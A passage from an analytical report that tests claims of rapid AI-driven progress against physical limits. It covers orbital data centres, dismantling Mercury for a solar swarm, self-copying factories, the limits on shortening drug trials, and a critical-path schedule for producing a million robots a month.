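The price hasn't followed the curve so far. By March 2026 SpaceX had passed four doublings, which should have brought the price to about $700, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues themselves use $3,600 as the current Falcon 9 price. SpaceX's costs may well have fallen further than its prices, since some estimates put its margin as high as 75%. The forecast of $200 therefore depends mainly on Starship meeting its targets for reuse.

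### Which parts work already

SpaceX already mass-produces satellites with solar panels, radiators and laser links. Starcloud, a start-up, put a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit in November 2025. Google has tested its chips for radiation on the ground by running them in a proton beam. The memory began to behave irregularly at nearly three times the dose expected over five years. The beam also caused silent errors, at a rate equivalent to about nine per chip per year in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this error rate is acceptable for answering users' queries but don't yet know how it would affect training.

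Google has demonstrated the fast laser link only on a laboratory bench, at 1.6 terabits a second in both directions combined, and has only simulated the 81-satellite formation. Google's paper leaves cooling and repairs for later work. Ground data centres rely partly on human maintenance, according to *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026), whereas a satellite would have to carry spare chips.

Training large models is harder in orbit than running them, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly. The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026) estimates that matching a 1 GW training centre would take about 10,000 satellites flying a few hundred metres apart. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) avoids the need for a formation by mounting the chips along one long panel and connecting them with copper, but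 it describes a system designed for running models.

It is uncertain whether any of this will be cheaper than building on the ground. The Decoder reports that Jeff Bezos, who owns a rival rocket company, expects that to take up to 20 years. SpaceX has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable.

### Taking Mercury apart

A Dyson swarm would need far more material than rockets could carry from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose to get it by dismantling Mercury. They want the swarm to power probes to other galaxies, as part of an argument about why nobody has seen aliens. Their schedule rests on five assumptions:

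1. The project starts with 1 square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
2. Collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power at the planet.
3. A tenth of that power lifts material off Mercury, which takes 9 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram. The rest goes to processing and losses.
4. Material takes five years to become a working collector in orbit.
5. Half of the planet is suitable for collectors.

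Spreading half of Mercury's mass over a sphere with the radius of its orbit would give 3.92 kg per square metre, equivalent to an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance averages about 9 kW per square metre, so the first array delivers 3 GW. A tenth of that power lifts 33 kg of material a second, or about a million tonnes a year. Half of this material makes 134 square kilometres of new collectors. A collector generates as much energy as was used to make it in less than three days, but only starts after the five-year delay.

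The growth rate follows from the delay formula used earlier for factories, *g* = *a* × e^(−*gτ*). With *a* at 134 a year and *τ* at five years, *g* is 0.98 a year, a doubling time of eight and a half months. Making the collectors ten times thinner would raise the growth rate by much less than tenfold, because it depends mostly on the delay.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone after 31 years and 85 days. Applying this formula to their assumptions gives about 35 years. If all the lifted material becomes collectors, the result falls to between 31 and 32 years, so they may have left the fifth assumption out of the feedback loop. The last collectors would reach their orbits five years after Mercury was gone.

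The project removes most of Mercury's mass in the final year. Ten years before the planet is gone, the project has removed about 0.003% of it. Four years before, it has removed 1%, and one year before, a quarter. Anyone judging progress by the mass moved would see almost nothing for three decades. The tester therefore needs to check the doubling time, because a small error in it moves the finish by decades.

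### Slower doubling

The table repeats the calculation, changing one assumption at a time. The last row replaces the model with a doubling of the collectors every five years, about as fast as China doubled its electricity output in the 2000s.

| Change | Doubling time | Years until Mercury is gone | Years to remove the last 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 months | 35 | 2 |
| First array 1,000 times larger | 8.5 months | 28 | 2 |
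| A tenth as much power for lifting | 13.5 months | 58 | 3 |
| Processing takes ten years | 15 months | 62 | 3 |
| Doubling every five years | 60 months | about 275 | 13 |

Starting with a thousand times more panels saves only seven years, while doubling the processing time adds 27. A delay of that size matters for a scenario that dates a swarm to a particular decade. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works, which is true for their purpose because 30 and 60 years are both very short on a galactic timescale.

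The calculation also covers energy but not equipment. Mines, smelters, launchers and the factories that make them would all have to double along with the collectors. The energy budget is generous, at about 160 MJ per kilogram of finished collector, several times what steelmaking uses on Earth today. But supply chains and construction also take time, and Binder's automated industry on Earth needs 9 to 14 months to double. Going from 1 square kilometre to the full swarm takes 55 doublings, or 41 to 64 years at that pace.

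Heat would be another problem near the end. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, nearly all of it in the last four years. If the launchers also released a tenth of that amount as waste heat, and the planet had to radiate it, the surface would reach about 4,300 K, hot enough to boil iron. The launched material could carry the heat away if it left several hundred degrees hotter than it started. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the cooling of the core as a concern but don't estimate the waste heat. Processing the material would release far more heat, so the factories would have to be in space, with their own radiators.

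### Trillions of tons by 2035

*AI 2027* claims much less than a full swarm. Its two trillion tons is about six billionths of Mercury's mass. At 3.92 kg per square metre, that would make collectors with an area equal to the Earth's entire surface.

The claim still fails if the material comes from Earth by rocket. The 400 billion tons a year calculated earlier is about four times what people now mine, harvest and pump. Lifting it out of Earth's gravity would take an average of at least 800 TW, 40 times present energy use, even with perfectly efficient launchers. Starships would need more than a thousand times the world's natural gas production.

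Mercury would be easier, but five years is too short on Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions. Their first array lifts about 5 million tonnes in the five years before any new collector starts work, and the project takes about 17 years to reach 2 trillion tonnes. If processing took one year instead of five, the number of collectors would double every ten weeks and the project would reach 2 trillion tonnes in just under five years. The 2035 date therefore requires a working mine and array on Mercury in 2030. NASA's MESSENGER probe took more than six years to enter orbit around the planet, because a spacecraft has to shed so much speed to do so. A more powerful rocket could get there in months, but its builders would have to start well before 2030.

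The Moon is days from Earth, and lifting a kilogram off it takes less than a third as much energy as lifting one off Mercury, though a solar panel there gets about a seventh as much sunlight. SpaceX says in its investor filing that a lunar base would enable AI computing to grow by terawatts a year. It looks to the Moon for that growth because launching one terawatt (1,000 GW) a year from Earth would take nearly 400 flights a day, as the launch table shows.

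### Factories that copy themselves

A mine on the Moon or Mercury can grow exponentially only if it makes its own equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 NASA study's design for a lunar factory that would copy itself. Its seed would weigh about 100 tonnes and make a copy in about a year, using sunlight and lunar soil.

The study cited earlier estimates that a factory in space could make 90 to 96% of its own mass from local material. The remaining 4 to 10% would come from Earth as parts that are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, bearings and precision instruments. Engineers nicknamed these "vitamin parts".

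That share matters because the imports needed grow as fast as the number of factories. If 5% of each copy came from Earth, the first copy would need 5 tonnes of imports. After ten annual doublings there would be about a thousand factories, and the next doubling would need 5,000 tonnes, two thirds of everything SpaceX has launched. Ten doublings later it would need 5 million tonnes. Making 95% of each factory locally therefore yields 20 tonnes of factory per tonne launched, but launch capacity still limits growth.

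Almost none of the mass of two trillion tonnes of satellites could be imported from Earth. If rockets lifted a million tonnes a year for five years, with each year's cargo more than 100 times everything SpaceX has launched to date, imports could still make up only 2.5 parts per million of the mass. The factories would have to make nearly all their own chips, which even the most advanced industrial countries depend on one another to produce.

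Estimates of how fast a space factory could copy itself also vary widely. Armstrong and Sandberg cite a 1980 design by Robert Freitas for a fusion-powered probe with a 500-tonne replicator, which would take 500 years to copy itself, mostly because it gathers fuel slowly. They prefer a 30-gram replicator that borrows ideas from acorns, roots and centipedes, and expect people to be able to make such machines "over the next few millennia". Their 31 years start only once people can do so, so a scenario writer who uses the figure also has to explain how AGI would produce the machines in a few years.

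Little of the sequence has happened anywhere. Astronauts and robots have brought back less than half a tonne of rock from the Moon, and an experiment on a Mars rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the local air. Nobody has smelted metal from ore on another world, launched cargo from one with an electromagnetic track or landed a working machine on Mercury. Engineers could test the most important step on Earth first by building a factory that makes a complete copy of itself from raw rock.

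## How much medical research can be hurried

The speed of curing diseases is limited by how long bodies take to respond to a treatment and how many people researchers have to watch before they can tell whether it works. Heat, ore and launch capacity hardly limit this work, because it takes far less energy and material than building robots or satellites.

### The claims

In 2024 Amodei guessed that biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, including treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, 95% fewer cancer deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's and a human lifespan of about 150 years. In April 2025 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI could end all disease "maybe within the next decade or so", according to Hindustan Times' *AI could end all diseases in the next 10 years*. In November 2026 Amodei told investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and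 mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*.

The period in Amodei's 2024 claim begins when powerful AI exists, while the period in his newer claim begins now and ends by late 2036. If powerful AI arrived in 2029, it would have seven years under the newer claim. *AI 2027* allows about two years after AI surpasses people.

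Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Scientists often make these discoveries later than they could have. They had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. He argues that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast.

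Dario Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year. He lists five limits on what intelligence can do: the speed of the physical world, missing data, the complexity of living things, human rules and physical laws. He expects AI to find ways around most of them over time, but not physical laws.

The argument is about discoveries, but a cure also needs trials in people. Amodei allows about a year for each drug and "a few tries". Three successive tries would fit into a decade at one year each, but would take 30 years at ten years each.

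### From target to approval

A drug project starts with a target, often a protein that helps cause the disease. Chemists keep making molecules that act on it until they have a candidate drug, which researchers then test in animals. Phase I trials test for a safe dose in a small group of people. Phase II trials test for signs of benefit, usually in a few hundred patients, and Phase III trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands.

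*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the lengths of each trial phase and the regulator's review, which total 10.5 years. The figure for finding a molecule comes from *AI Meets IPF*, an article by the drug company Insilico Medicine. The other entries are rough estimates.

| Stage | Length now | Biological waiting | Recruitment | Manufacture and paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
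| Finding a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | days to weeks per round of cell tests | none | making each new molecule |
| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | up to 9 months of dosing | none | a clean batch for human use |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | days to weeks at each dose | months | permission to start |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | weeks to 18 months per patient | a year or more | planning the next trial |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 4 weeks to 5 years per patient | a year or more | production at factory scale |
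| Review | 1.3 years | none | none | all of it |

Clinical trials are not getting faster. *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026), by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, puts median clinical development at 10 years in 2025. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) puts it at 8.9 years in 2024 and reports that the time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. If each of three trials took 16.3 months to enrol, recruitment would account for about four of the ten years. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (IQVIA Institute, 2026) reports that the gaps between trials also grew by three months.

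Much of the decade is therefore not due to biology. The cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9 years from its first trial to its marketing application, while the median for rare-disease drugs approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023 was 7.2 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*.

Most candidates also fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates of 47.3% in Phase I, 28.0% in Phase II, 55.0% in Phase III and 91.8% at review. Together, these rates mean that 6.7% of candidates entering Phase I are approved, or one in 15. The overall rate is 8.4% for infectious diseases, 5.3% for neurology and 4.7% for cancer. These rates count each pairing of drug and disease separately, so the chance that a drug succeeds against at least one disease is higher.

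Running trials in parallel can make up for failures without adding time. If each candidate has a 6.7% chance of approval, 34 independent candidates give a 90% chance of at least one approval, and only four or five of them would reach Phase III. But candidates based on the same mistaken theory of the disease tend to fail together.

### Why a pandemic gives quick answers

Many large trials compare how often something happens in two groups, such as an infection, a fracture or a death. With groups of equal size, the number of events a trial needs for a 90% chance of detecting a real effect is roughly

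events = 42 / (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the event rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. A drug that cuts events by 20% needs about 840 of them, one that halves them needs 88, and one that cuts them by 80% needs only 16. This supports Amodei's point that many trials are huge because the drugs barely work.

The more common the events are, the faster they accumulate. Moderna's Covid vaccine trial had about 30,000 volunteers, and people in the placebo group were falling ill at a rate of about 6% per year. At that rate, a trial of the same size would reach 88 cases in less than four weeks if the vaccine halved the risk. If the disease were 100 times rarer, the trial would take more than six years.

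The British RECOVERY trial tested treatments for patients in hospital with Covid. It counted deaths within 28 days, and about a quarter of patients on usual care died in that time. The trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, and on 16 June the researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%. Recruitment took only weeks because more than 170 hospitals enrolled patients using very simple forms. Dexamethasone was already in hospital pharmacies, and doctors knew its side effects.

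Dementia trials are much slower. A trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab in about 1,800 people with early symptoms took 18 months to show that the drug slowed decline by 27%. Prevention trials take longer still, because the brain changes start 15 to 20 years before symptoms. People who would fall ill in a trial's first few years already have much of the damage when it begins, so a drug that only stopped new damage would show little benefit until later.

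In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo argues that better drugs raise the success rate of trials but don't make them run faster. She is replying to Amodei, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Her example is osteoporosis, where a rat model predicts human results so well that 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed, against an average of about 57.8%. Those trials still follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because fractures are rare. They cost $500 million to $1 billion each, and only two candidates remain in late-stage trials.

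As Amodei could point out, the formula implies that a trial of a far stronger drug would need far fewer fractures. But trials also have to find side effects, which don't appear sooner when a drug is more effective. To rule out a side effect that occurs in more than one person in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people without seeing it. If the side effect takes three years to develop, they have to follow those people for three years. A one-year trial is plausible for a powerful drug that works quickly and is taken briefly, but much less so for a pill that people take for decades.

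### The shortest timeline for a new infection

Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine is a good starting point for estimating the minimum development time. Times in the table run from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to US emergency authorisation on 18 December. The shorter times are estimates that assume trial sites are ready and the virus is spreading widely.

| Step | Moderna, 2020 | Shortest plausible | What sets the minimum |
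|---|---|---|---|
| First doses | 9 weeks | 5 weeks | making the RNA, then two weeks to check that no microbes grow |
| Safety and dose trial | 19 weeks | 6 weeks | two doses four weeks apart, then two weeks for the immune response |
| Large trial | 16 weeks | 12 weeks | two weeks to recruit, four between doses, six of follow-up |
| Review | 5 weeks | 1 week | checking the data |
| Total | 49 weeks | 24 weeks | |

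About 18 of the 24 weeks are spent waiting for biological processes. Manufacturing adds no time if factories make doses during the trials, as they did in 2020, when governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

Amodei writes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. Nine months matches the time from Moderna's first injection to its emergency authorisation, though full approval took another 13 months. On the shortest timeline, authorisation comes 19 weeks after the first injection, more than twice his two months. Regulators could reach two months only by authorising the vaccine based on antibody levels, before the large trial showed that it prevented illness.

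Moderna also started with years of research on mRNA and on related coronaviruses. Researchers have sought an HIV vaccine for about 40 years without success, so the 24 weeks apply only where scientists already know what the immune system has to attack.

### The shortest timeline for a drug that slows ageing

A drug that slows ageing hardly changes the death rate at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. If a drug halved the pace of ageing, a 70-year-old who took it for four years would have the risk of a 72-year-old instead of a 74-year-old, a 16% reduction. After one year the reduction would be only 4%.

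The table applies the event formula to people who start at 70, when about 2% die each year.

| Length of follow-up | Participants if the drug halves the pace of ageing | Participants if it slows ageing by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 510,000 | 3.2 million |
| 5 years | 28,000 | 170,000 |
| 10 years | 2,800 | 16,000 |

Researchers can therefore save time by recruiting more people, but the number needed rises steeply. Doing the trial in two years instead of five takes 18 times as many participants.

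A fast project would need these steps:

1. Design a molecule, with AI doing most of the work (6 months).
2. Treat middle-aged mice until most of them have died, and run safety tests in other animals at the same time (18 months).
3. Find the right dose in people (1 year).
4. Recruit 28,000 volunteers (6 months) and follow them (5 years).
5. Review the results (3 months).

The total is almost nine years for a drug that halves the pace of ageing, and almost 14 for one that slows it by a fifth, which would need a ten-year trial. The stronger drug fits within Amodei's ten years only if work starts as soon as powerful AI arrives and the first batch of molecules includes the successful one. Even then, the trial would show that fewer people died in their early seventies, but not that people live to 150. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that researchers might double the human lifespan within 5 to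 10 years without yet knowing they had.

Some choices would make such a trial shorter or smaller. People of 80 die more than twice as often, so a trial could enrol fewer of them, although the benefit would still take years to build up. Counting heart attacks, cancers and dementia along with deaths would give more events. A treatment that repaired existing damage, instead of slowing new damage, could show a benefit much sooner.

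### Short cuts

A surrogate measure is a marker, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stands in for how patients feel or how long they live. Trials that use one can finish years earlier. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on surrogates, complete clinical development about three years faster. According to Teslo, the US drug regulator (the FDA) accepts short-term surrogates in 92% of approvals for blood cancers and about half of those for solid tumours, and blood cancers attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours.

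Some surrogates, such as the amount of HIV in the blood, predict outcomes reliably enough that regulators approve drugs based on them. Other surrogates have misled doctors. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial published in 1989 showed that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. Of 46 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, fewer than half had been shown in later trials to help patients live longer or better after more than five years.

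Ageing has no proven surrogate, meaning a marker that can stand in for survival in a trial. Amodei thinks reliable markers may be the most important thing missing from ageing research, and several laboratories estimate biological age from chemical marks on DNA. But the best proof that lowering such a score makes people live longer is a trial that waits for deaths. The first ageing drug would have to go through that long trial, unless regulators accepted an unproven marker. Later drugs could be faster if they worked in a similar way. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to win acceptance for bone density as a surrogate, even though the science was much further along. She blames the delay on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process.

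Human tissue models are cells grown on small devices that imitate an organ. In a test on 27 drugs, a liver chip caught 87% of those that had injured patients' livers after passing animal tests, and gave no false alarms. Such chips could prevent some drugs from failing late in development. A liver chip cannot show whether a drug will preserve someone's memory in ten years, because it contains no brain tissue and does not last that long.

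Simulation works where scientists already understand the biology. Since 2008 the FDA has accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps, because researchers know well how insulin and food change blood sugar. No model of Alzheimer's is nearly as good, since researchers still disagree about its cause. AI might build better models, but Teslo points out that it would have to learn from human data, which come from trials. She proposes running many more small early trials.

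Overlapping trials save time without changing the evidence. Covid vaccine makers started each phase before finishing the previous one, and RECOVERY compared several drugs with one shared control group. Companies normally rarely overlap phases, because they risk paying for a large trial of a drug that fails. With plenty of money and AI to plan the work, they could remove most gaps between phases.

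Governments changed several rules in 2025 and 2026. The FDA began offering some drug makers a review of one to two months instead of ten to twelve, and said one large trial would normally be enough instead of two. It also started replacing animal tests for antibody drugs. In April 2026 Britain wrote into law the combined ethical and regulatory review that had been its standard route for new drug trials since 2022.

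These changes save less time than they seem to. Review takes 1.3 of the 10.5 years, so cutting it to two months would leave more than nine. Companies often run their two large trials at the same time, so dropping one mainly reduces spending and the number of patients needed. Teslo would go further and copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there start dosing about twice as fast as in the United States. None of these changes shortens the time patients must spend on the drug.

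### Drugs that AI has designed so far

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The gains so far come early in the process. Insilico says it now takes an average of 13 months to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate, which would save one and a half to three of the 14 to 16 years in the table of stages.

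AI-designed molecules also do better in Phase I. *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* (Dubach) cites a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues that found success rates of 80–90%, against 40–65% historically. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports a 75% success rate for small companies that use AI, well above the rate for similar companies that don't, although the sample is small. In Phase II, both analyses found that AI drugs did no better than others. Phase I mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and the body absorbs it, which chemists can design for. Phase II tests whether acting on the drug's biological target helps the patient, and most AI projects so far have aimed at known targets.

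If Phase I success rose to 75% and Chancellor's other rates stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 6.7% to 10.6%. A company would then need about nine candidates for each approval instead of 15, but each candidate would take as long as before.

Insilico used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. In a Phase IIa trial of 71 patients, lung capacity in the highest-dose group rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in 12 weeks. The groups were small, and the trial was short for a disease that progresses over years. Phase III began in July 2026. Other candidates have failed. IntuitionLabs reports that the software company Schrödinger stopped developing its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths.

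Sceptics cite such failures. NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years* reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the ten-year claims "complete BS". Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. That is fair evidence about recent AI tools, but Amodei's claim is about AI that runs the whole research process.

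The psoriasis pill zasocitinib is closest to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, but IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based modelling, so it may not count as an AI-designed drug. It cleared the skin completely in more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate of an approved rival. Takeda expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027, more than four years after it agreed to buy the drug in December 2022, although the main trials needed only 16 weeks of treatment to show that it worked.

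## Putting the whole chain in order

The order test uses critical-path analysis, which finds the steps that set a project's finishing date. Engineers at the chemical company DuPont and the computer maker Remington Rand developed the method in the late 1950s.

### A five-step example

Suppose a company wants to open a small factory that makes gears.

| Step | Can start after | Months |
|---|---|---|
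| Design the gear | nothing | 2 |
| Put up the building | the design | 8 |
| Order and receive machine tools | the design | 6 |
| Hire and train workers | the design | 3 |
| Install the tools and test them | all the other steps | 3 |

The five durations add up to 22 months, but the factory opens after 13 because three of the steps overlap. Construction, the tool order and training all start in the third month, and installation begins when the building, the slowest of the three, is ready at the end of month 10. Design, construction and installation form the longest chain of dependent steps, called the critical path.

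The tools arrive at the end of month 8, so they could arrive two months late without delaying the opening. Planners call this spare time slack, or float. Training has five months of slack, and the steps on the critical path have none.

Slack in other steps also limits how much the company gains by speeding up a critical step. If builders finish in six months instead of eight, the factory opens two months sooner. Finishing in four months would not open it any earlier than finishing in six, because the tools still arrive at the end of month 8 and their delivery is now on the critical path.

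Steps can also overlap. If half the hall is ready after six months of building, technicians can start installing tools there while crews finish the rest, and the factory opens after 11 months. However, a late change to the building could force them to redo some of the work.

### The steps to a million robots a month

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, so this timeline starts on 1 January 2028. The type of robot matters a great deal, since factories already make more than a million drones and more than two million wheeled robots a month. The test first assumes that all the robots are humanoids, which need precision gears.

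Converted car plants could supply the floor space in one round, because building a million humanoids a month would take up about 15% of the world's car factories. Gears would take longer, because even if output doubles by 2028 as planned, it would be enough for only about a million humanoids a year, a twelfth of what the claim requires. The test assumes that toolmakers can't equip a twelvefold expansion all at once, so gear makers expand in two rounds, multiplying output by about three and a half each time.

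The table gives each step a fast, a central and a slow duration in months.

| Step | Can start after | Fast | Central | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and test the robot | the start | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| Build the first gear and motor plants | robot tests | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Convert or build the first robot factories | robot tests | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| Secure power | the start | 4 | 18 | 36 |
| Secure chips | the start | 5 | 12 | 36 |
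| Raise the first plants to full output | the five steps above | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Build the next generation of plants | the first plants' full output | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Raise those plants to full output | the next generation's opening | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| **A million robots a month** | | **21** | **45** | **90** |

The building times come from fast and ordinary Chinese projects, American conversions and new Western plants. For power, the fast case uses China's 2025 pace for solar, and the others use the shortest and longest waits for small gas turbines. The slow time for raising output is about a year, as it was for American aircraft plants in the Second World War. The fast time is about a fifth of that, in line with the speed-up Kokotajlo and colleagues assume for factory conversions.

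The testing times are assumptions. Engineers have to run a robot until parts wear out, change the design and run it again. Running day and night for 2,000 hours takes 12 weeks, and the table allows for one, three or six such rounds. Each round covers less than a tenth of the working life that Todd assumes for a robot. Testing a hundred robots at once finds more faults, and overloading the joints makes some faults appear sooner, but a fault that takes 1,500 hours to develop can still delay a round.

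Several rounds seem likely, because Epoch AI reports that most demonstrations show robots tuned for particular tasks and settings, and few show robots transferring a skill to new ones. Robots also typically work at a tenth to a third of human speed. At a third, a robot working 20 hours a day does slightly less than a person does in an eight-hour shift, and at a tenth it does two hours' worth of a person's work. The central case therefore assumes that robots don't make the second round of building any faster than the first.

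Gears and motors probably belong where they are in the chain. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* describes actuators as dependent on one of the least developed groups of suppliers. Batteries and computing, by contrast, can draw on the electric-car and electronics industries.

A million humanoids a month would need about 5 GW of chips a year if each robot had the computing power of one brain, a fifth of the AI chips that Enverus expects in 2030. In the fast case, robot makers outbid other buyers for wafers on existing lines. In the central case, chipmakers convert some lines, and in the slow case, the chips have to wait for new EUV tools. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on LessWrong, is similarly cautious. It argues that the production of leading-edge chips might not grow much faster over the next decade even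 if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed.

### The critical path in each case

In the central case, the critical path runs from robot tests to the first gear and motor plants, their rise to full output, the second generation of plants, and that generation's rise to full output. It ends 45 months after the start, in October 2031. The robot factories and the power supply each have three months of slack, and the chips have nine.

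The fast case ends in October 2029, and the slow case in July 2035. In both, the robot factories tie with the gear plants, so shortening only one would save no time. Power and chips have four to six months of slack. If the slow case used an American grid connection that took five years, power would join the critical path and add 18 months.

The central date agrees with the range of early 2031 to early 2032, which follows from Denain and Rivière's plausible output for 2030 if output then doubles every year. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both estimates use many of the same building times.

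Even the fast case finishes nine months after the end of 2028, the date in the race ending. But the million robots a month need not all be humanoids, since the race ending refers only to "a variety of robots". If nine in ten need no precision gears, the remaining 100,000 humanoids a month are close to the 80,000 that gear makers could supply by 2028, so the chain needs hardly any new gear plants. Testing, conversion and the rise to full output remain on the critical path. These steps take 12 months in the fast case, finishing at the end of 2028, and 24 months in the central case, finishing at the start of 2030.

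The race ending's date therefore works if nearly all the robots are simpler machines and all three steps take their shortest time. One extra round of testing would push it into 2029.

### What moves the date most

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the central case, starting from a chain in which governments have already waived permits.

| Change | Months | Date reached | Effect |
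|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | October 2031 | |
| Permits needed for each generation of plants | 48 to 54 | January to July 2032 | 3 to 9 months later |
| First gear plants and robot factories ready before 2028 | 42 | July 2031 | 3 months sooner |
| Building work day and night | 38 | March 2031 | 7 months sooner |
| First plants, power and chips all ready before 2028 | 33 | October 2030 | 12 months sooner |
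| Humanoids with a third as many precision gears | 30 | July 2030 | 15 months sooner |
| Nine machines in ten without precision gears | 24 | January 2030 | 21 months sooner |

Building the first plants early saves little time, because the wait for power then determines the schedule. Investors would also have to secure power and chips early to gain the full 12 months. After that, robot tests delay the first plants, and the second generation still has to follow.

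Stockpiling gears helps even less. A humanoid needs about ten gears of the two scarcest types, so a three-month stockpile for building a million robots a month would be 30 million gears. Factories now make about 5 million a year, so the stockpile would take their entire output for six years.

The row on day-and-night work assumes that it shortens building times by a third. Working three shifts doesn't cut them by two thirds, because concrete still has to cure and crews still wait for deliveries. Part of the gain is also lost because power, which arrives after 18 months, then sets the finish date.

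A simpler humanoid saves more time because it removes one round of gear-plant expansion. With a third as many precision gears per robot, gear output has to grow only fourfold, which takes roughly one round. The estimate includes an extra 12-week test of the new joints. Changing the mix of machines saves even more time, but the machines that replace humanoids can't do all the work a humanoid can.

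Permits matter least in this chain if builders apply early. Suppose each generation needs a 12-month permit. If builders submit the first application on day one, most of the wait overlaps with robot tests and the permit adds only three months. If they apply for the second generation only when the first plants open, they lose another six months. Permits might matter more for a project with a finished design and equipment in stock, which could be waiting only for its permit.

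With the simpler humanoid, and with plants, power and chips ready beforehand, the chain takes 18 months and ends in July 2029. With the fast durations as well, it takes nine months and meets the race ending's date. A scenario with a million humanoids a month by the end of 2028 therefore needs most of the favourable assumptions at once, including large investments made before the AI that justifies them exists.

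### Common errors

The most obvious mistake is to add up steps that run in parallel. Adding the eight central durations this way gives 84 months, which would push the claimed date back to 2035. Sceptics tend to make this mistake when they list every shortage and treat each as a separate delay.

The opposite mistake is to assume that everything can run in parallel. Gear plants and robot factories need many of the same machine tools and installation crews. If toolmakers had to equip the gear plants first, the robot factories would open 12 months later. The robot factories have three months of slack, so everything after them would slip by nine months. A tester should check whether two parallel steps depend on the same supplier.

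Counting a queue as build time makes a step look harder to shorten than it is. Most of the central 18-month estimate for power is time spent waiting for turbines. A project that converts a car plant might need little new power at first, because the plant already has a grid connection. A timeline based on how fast crews can build turbines would leave out that option.

Build times can also leave out work at the end. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives 168 days for building Tesla's Shanghai factory, while Denain and Rivière give eight months from breaking ground to trial production. The figures differ by about two and a half months, probably because the counts stop at different points. Neither includes the time to reach full output.

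Leaving out test cycles makes a scenario too fast. Without the robot tests and the two periods of raising output, the central case would take 30 months instead of 45. Writers easily overlook these steps because no construction starts and nothing opens during them.

### Whether superhuman planning shortens steps or removes them

Defenders of fast scenarios reply that a superintelligence would plan far better than people do. An AI that tracked everyone on a complicated project and adjusted the plan in real time, as Forethought suggests, could remove much of the idle time between tasks. Forethought also expects regulation and the pace at which people adapt to slow the introduction of such a system.

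A reader of Todd's post goes further, guessing that a superintelligence could study decades of data from car, rocket and robot companies and, within a week, plan how to refit existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. The reader expects production to reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, citing as evidence that SpaceX seems to work about five times faster than Blue Origin.

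The comparison is good evidence that organisations differ greatly in speed even under similar physical limits, but weaker evidence that an already fast builder could become five times faster again. In the reader's own example, planning shrinks to a week but the physical work still takes six months, so output is a twelfth of what *AI 2027* claims.

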